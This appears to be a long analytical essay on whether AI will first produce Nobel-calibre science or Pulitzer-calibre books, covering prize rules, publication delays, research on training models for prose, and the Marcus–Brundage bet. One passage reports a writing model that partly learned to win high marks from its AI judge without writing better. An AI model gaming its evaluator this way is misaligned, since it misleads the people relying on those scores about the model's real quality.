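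It is also easy to underestimate the human labour involved. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, about 0.3% of what the trained writers would have charged for a manuscript of that length, but this excludes the work of turning the raw output into a coherent book. The more of that work a person does, the more likely the book is to be good, but the harder it is to call it AI-authored.

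The premise that a book needs no laboratory holds for only some of the Pulitzer book categories, because four of the six are nonfiction. A historian may need documents that nobody has scanned, and a biographer may need to interview people who distrust strangers. Using AI for nonfiction can also introduce errors. Steven Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude while researching and writing *The Future of Truth*, a 2026 book about AI and truth, and several of its quotations from real people turned out to be invented, including one attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher. He had disclosed the tools in his acknowledgements, and he accepted responsibility for the errors, Defector reports.

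According to Yu, Luke Stoffel's memoir won a silver medal from the Independent Book Publishers Association in 2026, and he had openly used ChatGPT for its grammar and structure. But a memoir needs a life to describe, and this one described Stoffel's own.

That leaves fiction and poetry, and poetry is probably easier. A collection has no plot to sustain, and each poem is about as long as the passages on which fine-tuned models already beat trained writers. A person can also read a hundred candidates in an afternoon and keep the best ten. GPT-2 won in Slovakia with only that kind of help. An American poet with a 2026 model could try the same for a Pulitzer, although the jury might object if it knew.

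## The case that neither prize will go to a machine

Some sceptics expect AI to win neither prize, so they see little point in asking which it will win first. Some think the people who award the prizes will refuse to honour a machine, however good its work is. This affects only the award reading, because a refusal doesn't make the work worse. Others think machines lack something that great work needs, such as judgement, so they would fall short on the calibre reading too. And some think literature is one person communicating with another, so a machine's novel would be a lesser achievement even if every sentence were as good. Whether that affects the calibre reading depends on whether "calibre" means the quality of the text or the achievement of writing it.

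### What the Nobel rules allow

Alfred Nobel's will leaves each prize to "the person who" did the best work, and the Nobel Foundation's statutes seem to be written for human winners. A qualified nominator has to propose each candidate in writing, and nobody can apply for themselves. Winners receive a diploma, a medal and a cheque, and they lose the money if they haven't cashed the cheque by the following October. An AI system has no bank account, so it couldn't cash the cheque itself. Winners should also give a lecture if they can, which an AI system could do.

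This doesn't ban AI. The statutes never mention it, and neither do the more detailed rules for physics and chemistry in the Nobel Foundation's *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences*. Scientists may use as much AI as they like without telling the committee.

Nobel's will uses the word "person" for the peace prize as well as the science prizes, but the Nobel Foundation's *Special regulations for the award of the Nobel Peace Prize* allow institutions and associations to win, and the International Committee of the Red Cross has won three times. The bodies that award the science prizes could also honour an institution without any change to the statutes, so they could give the prize for an AI's discovery to the company that built the AI.

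Awarding a Nobel Prize to the AI itself would probably require an amendment to the Nobel Foundation's statutes. The Academy of Sciences has two votes on amendments, and the other three awarding bodies have one each. The Foundation's board may adopt a proposal only if it receives at least three of those five votes, so the Academy would need support from at least one other body. Even if the amendment passed, the word "person" would remain in Nobel's will.

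The committees are more likely to honour the people behind the system, as they did with AlphaFold. In that case, "an AI becomes a Nobel laureate" would be false, but "a discovery made by AI wins a Nobel" could be true. The rules are therefore a strong reason to doubt the first forecast but hardly any reason to doubt the second.

If a Nobel committee did reject a machine, outsiders wouldn't find out for at least 50 years, because the statutes keep nominations and deliberations secret for that long. The records of the 2027 prizes will stay closed until at least 2077.

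### Bans and disclosure rules at the book prizes

A machine can't be the author of a Pulitzer-winning book under the current rules, because it can't meet the citizenship or residency requirement. Five of the six book categories also specify "an American author". But the Pulitzer Prizes' book guidelines don't forbid a person from entering a book that AI wrote.

Starting with the 2027 prizes, that person must disclose the AI's role. The Pulitzer Prizes' *2027 Pulitzer Prize Contest Open to Music Entries* (2026) describes the new question as it applies to composers, who must state whether they used AI tools and how the tools contributed to the finished work. Book entries closed on 15 October (Pulitzer Prizes, 2026), and in May 2027 the Board will have this information for the first time when it chooses the winning books.

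The Board has been stricter about photographs. The Pulitzer Prizes' *2026 Journalism Submission Guidelines, Requirements and FAQs* requires entrants in the two photography categories to attest that they used no AI tools in the work. Entrants in written journalism only have to describe any innovative techniques they used, including AI. So far, the Board hasn't required novelists to make the same attestation as photographers.

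Marjorie Miller, the prizes' administrator, has nevertheless suggested that AI writing would be unwelcome. She said the news industry now has a better idea of where AI is appropriate and where it "might not" be, "such as in writing and editing stories" that might be considered for a Pulitzer, The Decoder reports. Her remark was about journalism and isn't a rule. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *报告称2026普利策奖5个获奖和3个入围项目披露使用AI创新高* (2026), gives a firmer version, in which she says entries should not rely on AI for writing or editing.

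The Board can keep AI-written books from winning without a ban, because members who share Miller's doubts can vote against any book whose author admits that AI wrote it. This is the best version of the argument that institutions will refuse to give AI the prizes, and I expect it to hold for at least several years.

The argument fails if authors lie, because a person who conceals the AI's part can still win. If the truth came out later, the winner might lose the prize. In 1981 the Washington Post gave back a Pulitzer after its reporter admitted that she had invented the boy in her story.

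Other literary prizes have gone further than the Pulitzers. The Caine Prize, whose 2026 winner is under review, bars AI-translated stories and AI-generated text from its 2027 entries, even if a person has edited or rewritten the generated text. Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) adds that grammar and spelling tools are still allowed. Publishers must declare any AI use, and the organizers need a writer's consent to run a story through an AI detector.

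RNZ's *Top writers ruled out of NZ book awards due to AI covers* explains that New Zealand's main book awards, the Ockhams, ban AI from every part of a book. The rule disqualified a story collection by Stephanie Johnson and a set of novellas by Elizabeth Smither because of their AI-made covers. Their publisher said the organizers had changed the guidelines in August, after the covers had been designed (Taipei Times, 2025). A ban this broad excludes books that people wrote, and it may become hard to maintain as AI spreads through ordinary design software.

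The Goncourt academy removed Thélyson Orélien's novel from its list, saying its role is to honour literature written by humans, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*. RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026) reports that all eight books on the academy's next list then went through the Pangram detector. But Chakrabarty and colleagues found that Pangram misses nearly all writing from fine-tuned models, so an author who used one could probably have passed.

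Institutions also sometimes clear writers accused of using AI. The Commonwealth Foundation investigated Jamir Nazir's disputed story, said it was satisfied that he had not used AI, and named him the overall winner, Dancey-Downs reports in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, a column for the British magazine Prospect.

### A prize that requires AI

On 21 October 2026 three French technology entrepreneurs launched the Prix Pascal, a prize for unpublished fiction in French "co-written with an artificial intelligence". They said that "only the work itself matters" (Okogba, 2026, *New literary prize launched for books 'written with AI'*). Entrants don't need a publisher or any particular nationality, but they must disclose their tools and methods (The Bookseller, *New literary prize Prix Pascal launches in France*) and submit their prompts (Dancey-Downs).

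The founders planned to close entries on 30 November and give the award in mid-December, although at the launch they had no jury and had not announced any prize money. They called it the first literary prize for books written with AI. It may be the first to require AI, but books written with AI had won prizes before. Yu notes that *The Library of Nonhuman Books* won the Robert Coover Award for electronic literature in 2020. Its makers built a machine that finds short poems in printed books and erases the words around them.

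The table shows how far the rules differ.

| Prize | What the rules forbid | What entrants must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel science prizes | Nothing about AI | Nothing about AI |
| Pulitzer, books from 2027 | Nothing about AI | Whether they used AI, and how |
| Pulitzer, written journalism | Nothing about AI | AI tools among their techniques |
| Pulitzer, photography | AI tools in the entered work | That they used none |
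| Caine Prize from 2027 | AI-generated text, even if edited, and AI translation | The publisher's declaration on AI |
| Prix Pascal | Fiction written without AI | Tools, prompts and process |

The Prix Pascal shows that some prize will always be open to machine-written fiction, but a new award without a jury can't give a book the standing of a Pulitzer. The prize may be most useful to forecasters for its prompts, which could show how much of a good story the AI wrote.

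### What three laureates think machines lack

In July 2026 Grove interviewed Nobel laureates at their annual meeting with young scientists in Lindau, Germany. Stefan Hell, who shared the 2014 chemistry prize, told him that a Nobel-worthy achievement requires a scientist to make a discovery, recognize that it matters and show how it will change science. Hell said that some people had come very close to prizewinning discoveries without seeing their importance. He compared them to the Vikings, who reached America almost 500 years before Columbus but whose reports changed nothing. In his view, AI produces all sorts of answers, but a person will have to understand when it is right, confirm the result in a laboratory and make sure the world hears about it.

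Hell's comparison works better for the award reading than for the calibre reading, because the Vikings reached America first even though they received no credit. Columbus received the credit, but he hadn't understood his discovery either. He thought he was heading for India, and other people had to work out what he had found. Human colleagues could do the same for an AI. Hell's argument is stronger against a system working alone, and Epoch AI's tests support him on that point.

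Walter Gilbert, who shared the 1980 chemistry prize, said that big discoveries happen when an experiment "finds something you did not expect". He worries that researchers who rely on language models will all ask the same narrow questions. He also pointed out that models learn from scientific papers, some of which contain errors or invented results. A young scientist at the meeting described pressure to test AI-generated hypotheses instead of riskier ideas.

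Much of this concerns how people use AI, and scientists followed fashions long before chatbots existed. An AI that runs experiments will get surprising results too, but it will have to notice them. Work in Omar Yaghi's laboratory is some evidence that AI can at least suggest things experts don't expect. His team gave ChatGPT a page and a half about their crystal chemistry. Most of its suggestions were obvious, but a few were ideas the team would never have had. After three rounds of experiments over two weeks, they had made a material more crystalline than any previously reported.

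Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize, still doubts that AI will match human creativity and judgement any time soon, because people "can operate in chaos much more flexibly than a computer". He also argues, more convincingly, that AI could change what wins a Nobel. When new materials were scarce, one with a remarkable property could open up a field and win the prize. If AI makes such materials plentiful, choosing the right question will become harder than finding answers. In that case, he expects the prizes to go to people whose work changes society.

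If Yaghi is right, the standard will rise as machines improve. A material that would have won in 2025 might be routine in 2035, and AI could make hundreds like it without making anything the committee considered prizeworthy. A forecaster using the calibre reading can avoid this problem by comparing the AI's work with past winners.

Two other laureates were more optimistic. Craig Mello, a winner of the 2006 medicine prize, predicted that AI might eventually run whole research programmes without human input, especially if it controlled a robot. He said it could take on questions such as how life began. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 chemistry prize, said that AI had gone from being like a junior research assistant to being like a colleague. He expects all experiments to be automated in less than ten years, with students designing them and robots carrying them out.

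Levitt's prediction fits much of what the sceptics said, since his students still decide what to test. Only Mello described a machine that could make a discovery alone, and he gave no date. Laureates know a great deal about how discoveries happen, but that doesn't make them good at predicting what AI will be able to do.

### What a model might lack as a novelist

The literary version of this argument is that models can only recombine what people have written. Leslie, in *Why AI will never supplant human novelists*, cites the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the text on the internet. A JPEG saves space by discarding some of a picture's detail, leaving an approximation. Leslie expects the next models to train on the output of current ones and produce worse text, until the writing degrades to garbage. Novelists would then have to keep supplying fresh material.

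Models have instead improved greatly since Leslie tried GPT-4, even though plenty of machine-written text has reached the internet in that time. Developers can also leave the worst prose from earlier models out of the training data.

Leslie's distinction between puzzles and mysteries holds up better. Information solves a puzzle, such as who committed the murder in a detective story, but only deepens a mystery, such as the nature of love. Readers still argue about what the green light means to Gatsby because F. Scott Fitzgerald never settles the question. Leslie thinks models are good at puzzles but can't write a book that leaves a mystery open, partly because they have only words to draw on and no experience of life.

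The mathematical results of 2026 disprove his claim that models write only "what is already known", but they don't test the rest of his argument, because a theorem is a puzzle in his sense. A blind comparison of 450-word passages doesn't test it either, since a mystery may need a whole novel to develop. If he is right, machines will fail on the calibre reading for fiction, and readers should be able to notice without knowing who wrote the book.

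### The argument from human authorship

The objection that literature is communication doesn't depend on any such failure. Suppose two novels are equally good, one by a machine and the other by a woman who spent ten years finding a way to describe her brother's death. Only her readers learn how another person sees the world, however much the machine's novel moves its readers. Krzysztof Gajos reads fiction to engage with another human, so he would presumably value only her novel in that way.

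Dancey-Downs takes a similar view of prizes, which she regards as recognition for writers, and she calls the Prix Pascal a "dispiriting provocation". She also objects that AI companies train their models on stolen books, which is a reason to withhold a prize however well a model writes. That objection wouldn't apply to a model trained only on books whose authors had consented.

Chess shows how such a view can last. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and programs have since become far stronger than any person. The world championship is still only for people, because spectators want to know who the best human player is. Literary juries could likewise keep their prizes for people after machines write better novels, and the award reading might then stay false indefinitely.

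A defender of machine writing can reply that readers often know little about an author. Elena Ferrante has kept her identity secret, and this has not hurt her novels. But her readers assume she is a person, and many would probably feel cheated if they learned otherwise, though some might find the books as good as before. En Shijima, who won a Hoshi award in 2026, described working with AI as closer to "choosing" than "writing", according to Yu. A reader who cares about human communication could still find some of it in those choices.

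For fiction and poetry, the argument from authorship doesn't affect the calibre reading if judges assess only the text. If they also count the human achievement behind it, a machine fails by definition, so a forecast that it will fail can't be wrong. Memoir is different because authorship affects the quality of the text itself. The Pulitzer category requires a "factual memoir or autobiography", and a machine's account of its own childhood would be false.

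## Which points decide the order

People who expect science first, literature first or no prize for machines mostly agree about what AI has done so far, but they disagree about how long the Nobel committees will take to honour an AI discovery, whether training on mathematics and programming also improves a model's prose, how much human help to allow, and what to do about authors who hide their use of AI. New evidence could change a fair-minded person's mind on each of these points.

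### How long a Nobel takes

The wait for a science Nobel has grown. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) found that 61% of physics prizes before 1940 came within ten years of the discovery, but only about 15% of those after 1985 did. *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature* (James, 2025) gives average delays for 712 prizewinning papers published between 1887 and 2010. James's averages include the early decades, when prizes came sooner, so they are well below the averages for roughly the ten years to 2023 in Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*.

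| Field | Average for papers of 1887–2010 | Recent average | Within 10 years, prizes after 1985 | Over 20 years, prizes after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 18.2 years | 26 to 30 years | 15% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 16.0 years | 30 years | 18% | 52% |
| Medicine | 16.7 years | 26 years | 9% | 49% |

All these figures cover only discoveries that have already won a prize. They leave out today's discoveries that will win decades from now, and the work of scientists who died before the committee could choose them, so the typical wait for a new discovery could be longer. The latest chemistry prize fits the trend. Henri Kagan won for a discovery he made in 1986, and Kenso Soai for work he published in 1995 and 2003, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026).

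AlphaFold's Nobel came three years after its 2021 paper, and CRISPR's took eight. Santo Fortunato, who worked on the 2014 study, told Scientific American that big discoveries have become rarer but tend to be recognized quickly. If he is right, a spectacular AI discovery might win a prize soon after it is made. Omar Yaghi expects AI to make little difference to the delay. He told Grove that it takes time to prove a discovery useful, even one that answers a 30-year-old question, and to be sure that it is not "a flash in the pan".

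AI could even lengthen the wait. The delay has been growing, possibly because scientists make more important discoveries than the committees have prizes to give. If AI doubles the number of discoveries and the number of prizes stays the same, the queue gets longer.

The type of discovery matters too. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) compares things scientists observed before they understood them with things they predicted and then observed. Discoveries of the first type took more than twice as long to win the prize, even counting from when the discovery was complete. An AI that confirms an existing theory might therefore win sooner than one that finds an effect nobody can explain.

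### When the order flips

On the award reading, science comes first only if:

discovery date + Nobel delay < publication date + Pulitzer delay

Suppose AI makes a Nobel-level discovery in June 2027 and writes a Pulitzer-level novel that is published in June 2032. On the calibre reading, science comes first by five years. On the award reading, the novel wins its Pulitzer in May 2033, eleven months after publication, so science comes first only if the discovery wins a Nobel by the October 2032 announcements, five years and four months after it was made.

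| Nobel delay | Discovery wins | Novel wins | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, like AlphaFold | 2030 | 2033 | Science |
| 8 years, like CRISPR | 2035 | 2033 | Literature |
| 26 years, the recent average in medicine | 2053 | 2033 | Literature |

With a 26-year delay, the novel could be published as late as 2052 and still win its prize first. So people who disagree about the award reading may have the same views about what AI can do and differ only about the committees.

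The rule uses the dates of the first works that win, which may not be the first that are good enough. A book gets one chance at a Pulitzer, and about a third of the juries' nominees win. If AI wrote one book of nominee standard each year from 2032, the first winner would on average be the third, published in 2034. In science, many discoveries can be candidates at once, which raises the chance that one wins. If ten AI discoveries each had an independent 10% chance of winning within ten years, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. The real chance would be lower because they would compete for the same few prizes.

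Someone who thinks juries will never honour a machine is in effect assuming an infinite delay, and should reconsider if the Pulitzer Board gives a prize to a book whose author has disclosed that AI wrote most of it. A forecaster who expects literature to come first because of the Nobel delay should reconsider if the committees reward another discovery made largely by AI within about five years. One who expects science to come first should reconsider if the best AI discoveries of the late 2020s still have no Nobel in 2035.

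### Does skill at mathematics carry over to prose?

If training on checkable tasks also makes a model a better writer, each advance in mathematics brings a Pulitzer-level book closer, and any lead science has should be short when the milestones are judged by calibre. If it doesn't, a book of that level won't come until developers find a good way to train on prose.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. Seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written which. Twenty pairs came from DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model and differ mainly in R1's extra training in reasoning. The students preferred R1's story 43% of the time. They preferred GPT-5, a reasoning model, to the older GPT-4o 60% to 63% of the time, though those two models probably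 differ in many other ways. All of these overall results are consistent with an even split. Individual students also differed widely, with one choosing the reasoning model in 37% of pairs and another in 80%. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from reasoning, but a large one would probably have shown up.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compared small models on a creative writing test that AI judges scored out of 100. Four models trained on mathematics scored between 40 and 68. Four that the researchers trained against a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, scored between 66 and 84. Three of the four mathematics models still beat the ordinary chat version of a similar model, so their lower scores don't show that training on mathematics made their writing worse. In the second group, one chat model rose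 from 55 to 84 whether or not the researchers trained it to reason before answering, so the gain came from training on something closer to the task, not from reasoning.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) gives more reason to think that skill in mathematics can carry over to other tasks. Models that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning did much better on other tasks than models that learned it by copying worked examples, which often got worse at those tasks. But the other tasks were ones like conversation and following instructions, which are very different from writing a novel.

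*R2-Write* (2026) suggests why prose gains so little. Reasoning models check their answers on mathematics problems and go back when they find a mistake, but they rarely do either on open-ended writing. A model may need some way to recognize a mistake in a story before it can go back and fix one.

Developers' priorities also affect the order. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in January 2026 that the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing after putting most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. A model can therefore get better at science and worse at prose in the same release, though its developer can later choose to work on the writing.

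### Training on judgements of prose

Training directly on prose requires a judge. Human judges are expensive and often disagree, as *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) notes, so developers train a second model to do the judging. The judge in *RLMR* (2025) learns from pairs of texts that people have ranked, and a separate model checks requirements such as length. *Writing-Zero* (2025) uses a judge that compares two texts and writes a critique.

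Such judges can be badly wrong. In the short story experiment, an AI judge preferred the reasoning model in 98% of pairs, although the researchers had chosen that judge because it agreed with human ratings of earlier stories. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to compare sections of good scientific papers with AI-written replacements. The models preferred the AI version 64% to 85% of the time. A writing model trained on such judgements would learn to write less like an expert.

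To fix this, they had the judge learn from experts. For fiction, they took older books, including some by Pulitzer and Nobel winners, and cut each one off mid-scene. A model wrote a continuation, and another model kept revising the marking criteria until the real author's version scored higher. The researchers then used these criteria to train a mid-sized model. Its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the human author gets 10. The best of the other models scored 6.8. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model to the original 19 times out of 20.

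This is the best evidence that developers can train prose much as they train mathematics, but the model was marked on the same criteria it was trained on. There are signs that it partly learned to get high marks from its judge rather than to write better. Its sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 for the human authors and 13 before training. In a parallel experiment on scientific papers, one round of training raised the model's score above the human score on the training criteria, but its score on a new set of criteria fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round brought that score back to 10.4.

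Developers can also skip the judge and fine-tune a model on good books. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts chose the AI's writing 17% of the time before fine-tuning and 62% after. Fine-tuning had also reversed experts' preferences in Chakrabarty's blind test. None of these methods has yet been shown to produce a good whole novel. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) suggests that one obstacle is that developers train assistants to answer questions and clear up uncertainty, while fiction often has to keep questions open.

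To test fairly whether training on checkable tasks improves fiction, researchers could take two copies of one model, train only one on such tasks, and ask expert readers to compare complete novels by both without knowing which copy wrote which. If the readers clearly preferred the copy with the extra training, anyone who expects literature to lag far behind science should predict a shorter gap. Anyone relying on general progress to produce a great novel should predict a longer gap if models keep getting better at mathematics for several more years and their novels don't improve.

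### How much human help to allow

If people are allowed to lead the work, both fields have already reached the milestone, with AlphaFold in science and the Pulitzer-winning investigations in journalism. If they can only choose the problem and guide the search, science is ahead, as long as mathematics counts as science. Claude supplied the main idea for the Riemann proof, and nobody has shown that a machine did as much for a Pulitzer-level book.

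Allowing even less human involvement starts to favour literature, because an AI doing chemistry needs people or robots to run its experiments. Robots can already do some of this work. *Will AI one day win a Nobel Prize?* (Ledel, 2024) describes Adam, a robot that Ross King and his colleagues presented in 2009. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast, tested them in the laboratory and found the functions of several genes. Its makers called these findings "modest" but "not trivial". King said in 2024 that such machines were still far from Nobel-worthy work.

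Two experiments suggest that people contribute most by deciding what to do. Li, Jin and colleagues had an AI agent design tests that other AI agents would find difficult. When the agent worked alone, it produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. On one topic, the score fell to 83 when a person gave the agent a one-sentence aim, and to 66 with a detailed plan and a set of sources. The score fell less on a second topic. If choosing a good question in the natural sciences is similarly hard for AI, removing people from research will harm science a lot.

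In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed 427 short stories through stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with a person or an AI at each stage. Readers rated the stories made entirely by AI as more creative than those made entirely by people, but the AI stories were more alike. Human planning made the stories more varied without making them less creative. Human revision also added variety but lowered the creativity ratings.

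So removing people did less harm to the stories than to the research task. Sameness shows up across many books, so a jury that reads only one may not notice it. But the readers and writers in this experiment weren't experts, and beating those writers is far easier than impressing a Pulitzer jury. Better evidence for either side would be a complete record of an AI working alone. In science, the record would run from choosing a question to a major discovery that another laboratory confirmed, and in literature, from a single instruction to a novel that experts ranked with recent finalists.

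### The author who doesn't tell

A company has good reason to announce a great discovery made by its AI, but a novelist has reasons to hide that an AI wrote a great book. AI-text detectors would probably miss the book if the novelist had fine-tuned the model. If it then won a Pulitzer, the literary milestone would have been reached, but forecasters couldn't score it because they wouldn't know an AI had written the book.

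This biases the public record towards science. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an AI-authored book wins a Pulitzer before an AI-authored discovery wins a Nobel, and that half of such books are never found to be AI-authored. In 100 such cases, literature would appear to come first in only 30. Observers would conclude that science came first in the other 70, and they would be wrong about 30 of those.

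The lack of a confirmed AI-authored winner is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The Pulitzer Board's new disclosure question will help only if authors answer it honestly. This is less of a problem if "Pulitzer-level" refers to a book's calibre, because researchers can produce a book with AI themselves, keep every draft and give it to expert readers.

### The likelier order on each reading

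For AI-assisted work, the dates settle most of the order, and the remaining uncertainty is about books. A book that won a Pulitzer before AlphaFold's Nobel had to be published by the end of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so few authors had time to write a book with ChatGPT by then. But a historian could have used older AI tools to search an archive.

The Pulitzer standard is easier for AI-authored work to reach in that juries nominate 18 American books a year, while the science Nobels honour only three to six pieces of work from the whole world. Books also need no experiments. But AI companies put more effort into science, and the evidence on AI prose comes mostly from short passages. On balance, the literature milestone is slightly more likely to come first if only the Nobel sciences count.

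| Reading | Likelier to come first | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Award, AI-assisted, including journalism | Pulitzer, by five months | Fairly firm, unless an earlier Nobel winner used AI without saying so |
| Award, AI-assisted, books only | Nobel | Moderate, because book authors didn't have to disclose AI |
| Calibre, AI-assisted | Science, by about three years over journalism | Fairly firm, and probably true for books as well |
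| Award, AI-authored | Book, if hidden winners count | Weak; close to even if only confirmed cases count |
| Calibre, AI-authored, counting mathematics | Science | Fairly firm, if posing the problem doesn't count as human help |
| Calibre, AI-authored, Nobel sciences only | Book | Very weak, little better than a coin toss |

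## The Marcus–Brundage bet and how to word a wager that can be settled

Gary Marcus, who doubts that AI will soon do Nobel-calibre work on its own, has a public bet on the question with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024. The list of tasks they published on 30 December 2024 includes both a Nobel-calibre discovery and Pulitzer-calibre books. Unlike most forecasts, the bet sets nearly the same standard for science and literature, but it leaves the hardest decisions to a panel of judges.

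### Ten tasks, eight needed

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new mainstream film, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Read new novels and answer similar questions, including about things the text only implies.
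3. Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times length and quality without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and nonfiction.
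8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

AI has to produce the books, screenplays and discoveries "with little or no human involvement", and the work has to be good enough to win a prize but doesn't have to win one. Both prize tasks therefore use the AI-authored, calibre reading. The match isn't perfect, because the discoveries have to be "paradigm-shifting", which plenty of Nobel-winning work is not, and "books, fiction and non-fiction" could mean that one superb novel isn't enough.

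If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. The two men will agree on the judges, who have broad discretion, may consult anyone and may take months. The judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, with a suggested limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A task can therefore count even if nobody has tried it. Ten unrelated systems wouldn't satisfy the terms, but developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree.

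The cost limit is hard to reconcile with the condition on human involvement, because ten person-weeks is about 400 hours, enough for a good editor to rewrite a weak novel. Marcus and Brundage presumably meant time spent setting up the system, but they didn't say so. They also set no allowance for laboratory costs, so the judges would have to decide whether a discovery that needed a year of experiments was within the limit.

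### What the odds reveal

The implied probability of a bet is the chance of winning at which a bettor expects to break even. It equals the bettor's stake divided by the total staked. For Brundage this is $20,000/$22,000, or about 91%. If he thought he had a 95% chance of winning, he would expect to gain 0.95 × $2,000 − 0.05 × $20,000 = $900. At 85% he would expect to lose $1,300. So if he cared only about the money, he must have thought his chance of winning was above 91%.

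Readers can infer very little about Marcus's beliefs from the same odds. His side of the bet is attractive to anyone who puts Brundage's chance of winning below 91%, so he might have thought it was 1% or 80%. The two men added a note advising readers against this inference.

Other bettors have published their beliefs as well as their odds. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 on a crash by the end of 2026 against $25,000 from Marcus (not Gary Marcus), which implies a probability of 16.67%. Remmelt put the chance at about 25% and Marcus put it at about 4%, so both would have considered the bet favorable at any implied probability between those two figures.

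Gary Marcus and Brundage also pledged to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes. If both would have given these sums to charity anyway, Brundage is risking control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000, and he still breaks even at 91% confidence. But he may think well of Marcus's charity, in which case losing would hurt him less than in an ordinary bet. The bet also publicises his views. For both reasons, he could reasonably have accepted it with confidence somewhat below 91%.

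Outside forecasters were far less confident. In January 2025 the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. At those odds, Brundage's expected loss was $16,260, and fair stakes would have required Marcus to put up about $4,900 for every $1,000 from Brundage. Metaculus users thought some of the individual tasks were much more likely over a longer period. For example, they gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to answer questions about a novel before 2030. The 83–17 split dates from the first weeks of the bet, well before AI solved any of the famous mathematical problems of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what forecasters would think now.

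### Whether Brundage needs the book

In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025*, Scott Alexander thought Brundage had accepted terms that were too favorable to Marcus. He worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but not quite write a Pulitzer-quality book. Marcus could then claim victory over the AI optimists, even though most people would have put such fast progress at around the 95th percentile.

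Brundage can win even if AI fails at both the books and the screenplays. He needs AI to do eight of the listed tasks, and there are eight others: the first six on the list, the Nobel-calibre discovery and the conversion of proofs.

But any other failure would lose Brundage the bet. Suppose AI makes the discovery, fails at the books and screenplays, and has a 90% chance of managing each of the other seven tasks. If the seven results are independent, the chance that it manages all of them is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. At 95% each, it is 70%. The true chance is somewhat higher because failures would probably be correlated. A model that invents facts, for example, would do badly at both obituaries and legal briefs. Even so, Marcus could easily win after AI had managed the hardest scientific task. Alexander was right to worry, although AI's failure to write the book wouldn't decide the bet by itself.

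The judges could fix most of this by publishing a verdict on each task. Marcus would win whether AI completed one task or seven, but seven that included a Nobel-calibre discovery would show much more progress.

### Where the bet stands

The bet is still open. Just after making it, Marcus (2025) predicted in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review of forecasts, marks this as correct and says AI has perhaps solved the reading task. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus put the total at no more than four, "or maybe any". On 2 September 2026, he wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number solved still looked to be "approximately zero".

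Marcus has a stake in a low count, and the count is now three months old. The proof task in particular looks closer to being achieved now that AI has written the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs in Lean. In both cases, though, AI formalized an argument it had helped to find, whereas the bet requires it to convert papers from the existing literature.

The test for that task is also strict. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording, Marcus and Brundage changed it to require the AI to convert every one of 20 papers from different areas. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time. The papers may use only results that formal libraries already contain, or that the AI can trace back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. The bettors left that number to be announced.

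Brundage doesn't seem to have published a count of his own. In 2025 he expected "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. That fits his side of the bet, but he called it a very rough forecast and gave no probability.

### A calibre bet that ended early

Litt has lost a bet on quality himself. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that AI wouldn't be able to write number theory papers good enough for the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's top journals, by 2030. He staked $750 against $250, so the bet made sense only if he was at least 75% confident of winning. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms. The AI would get no detailed mathematical guidance and up to $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt would be the judge.

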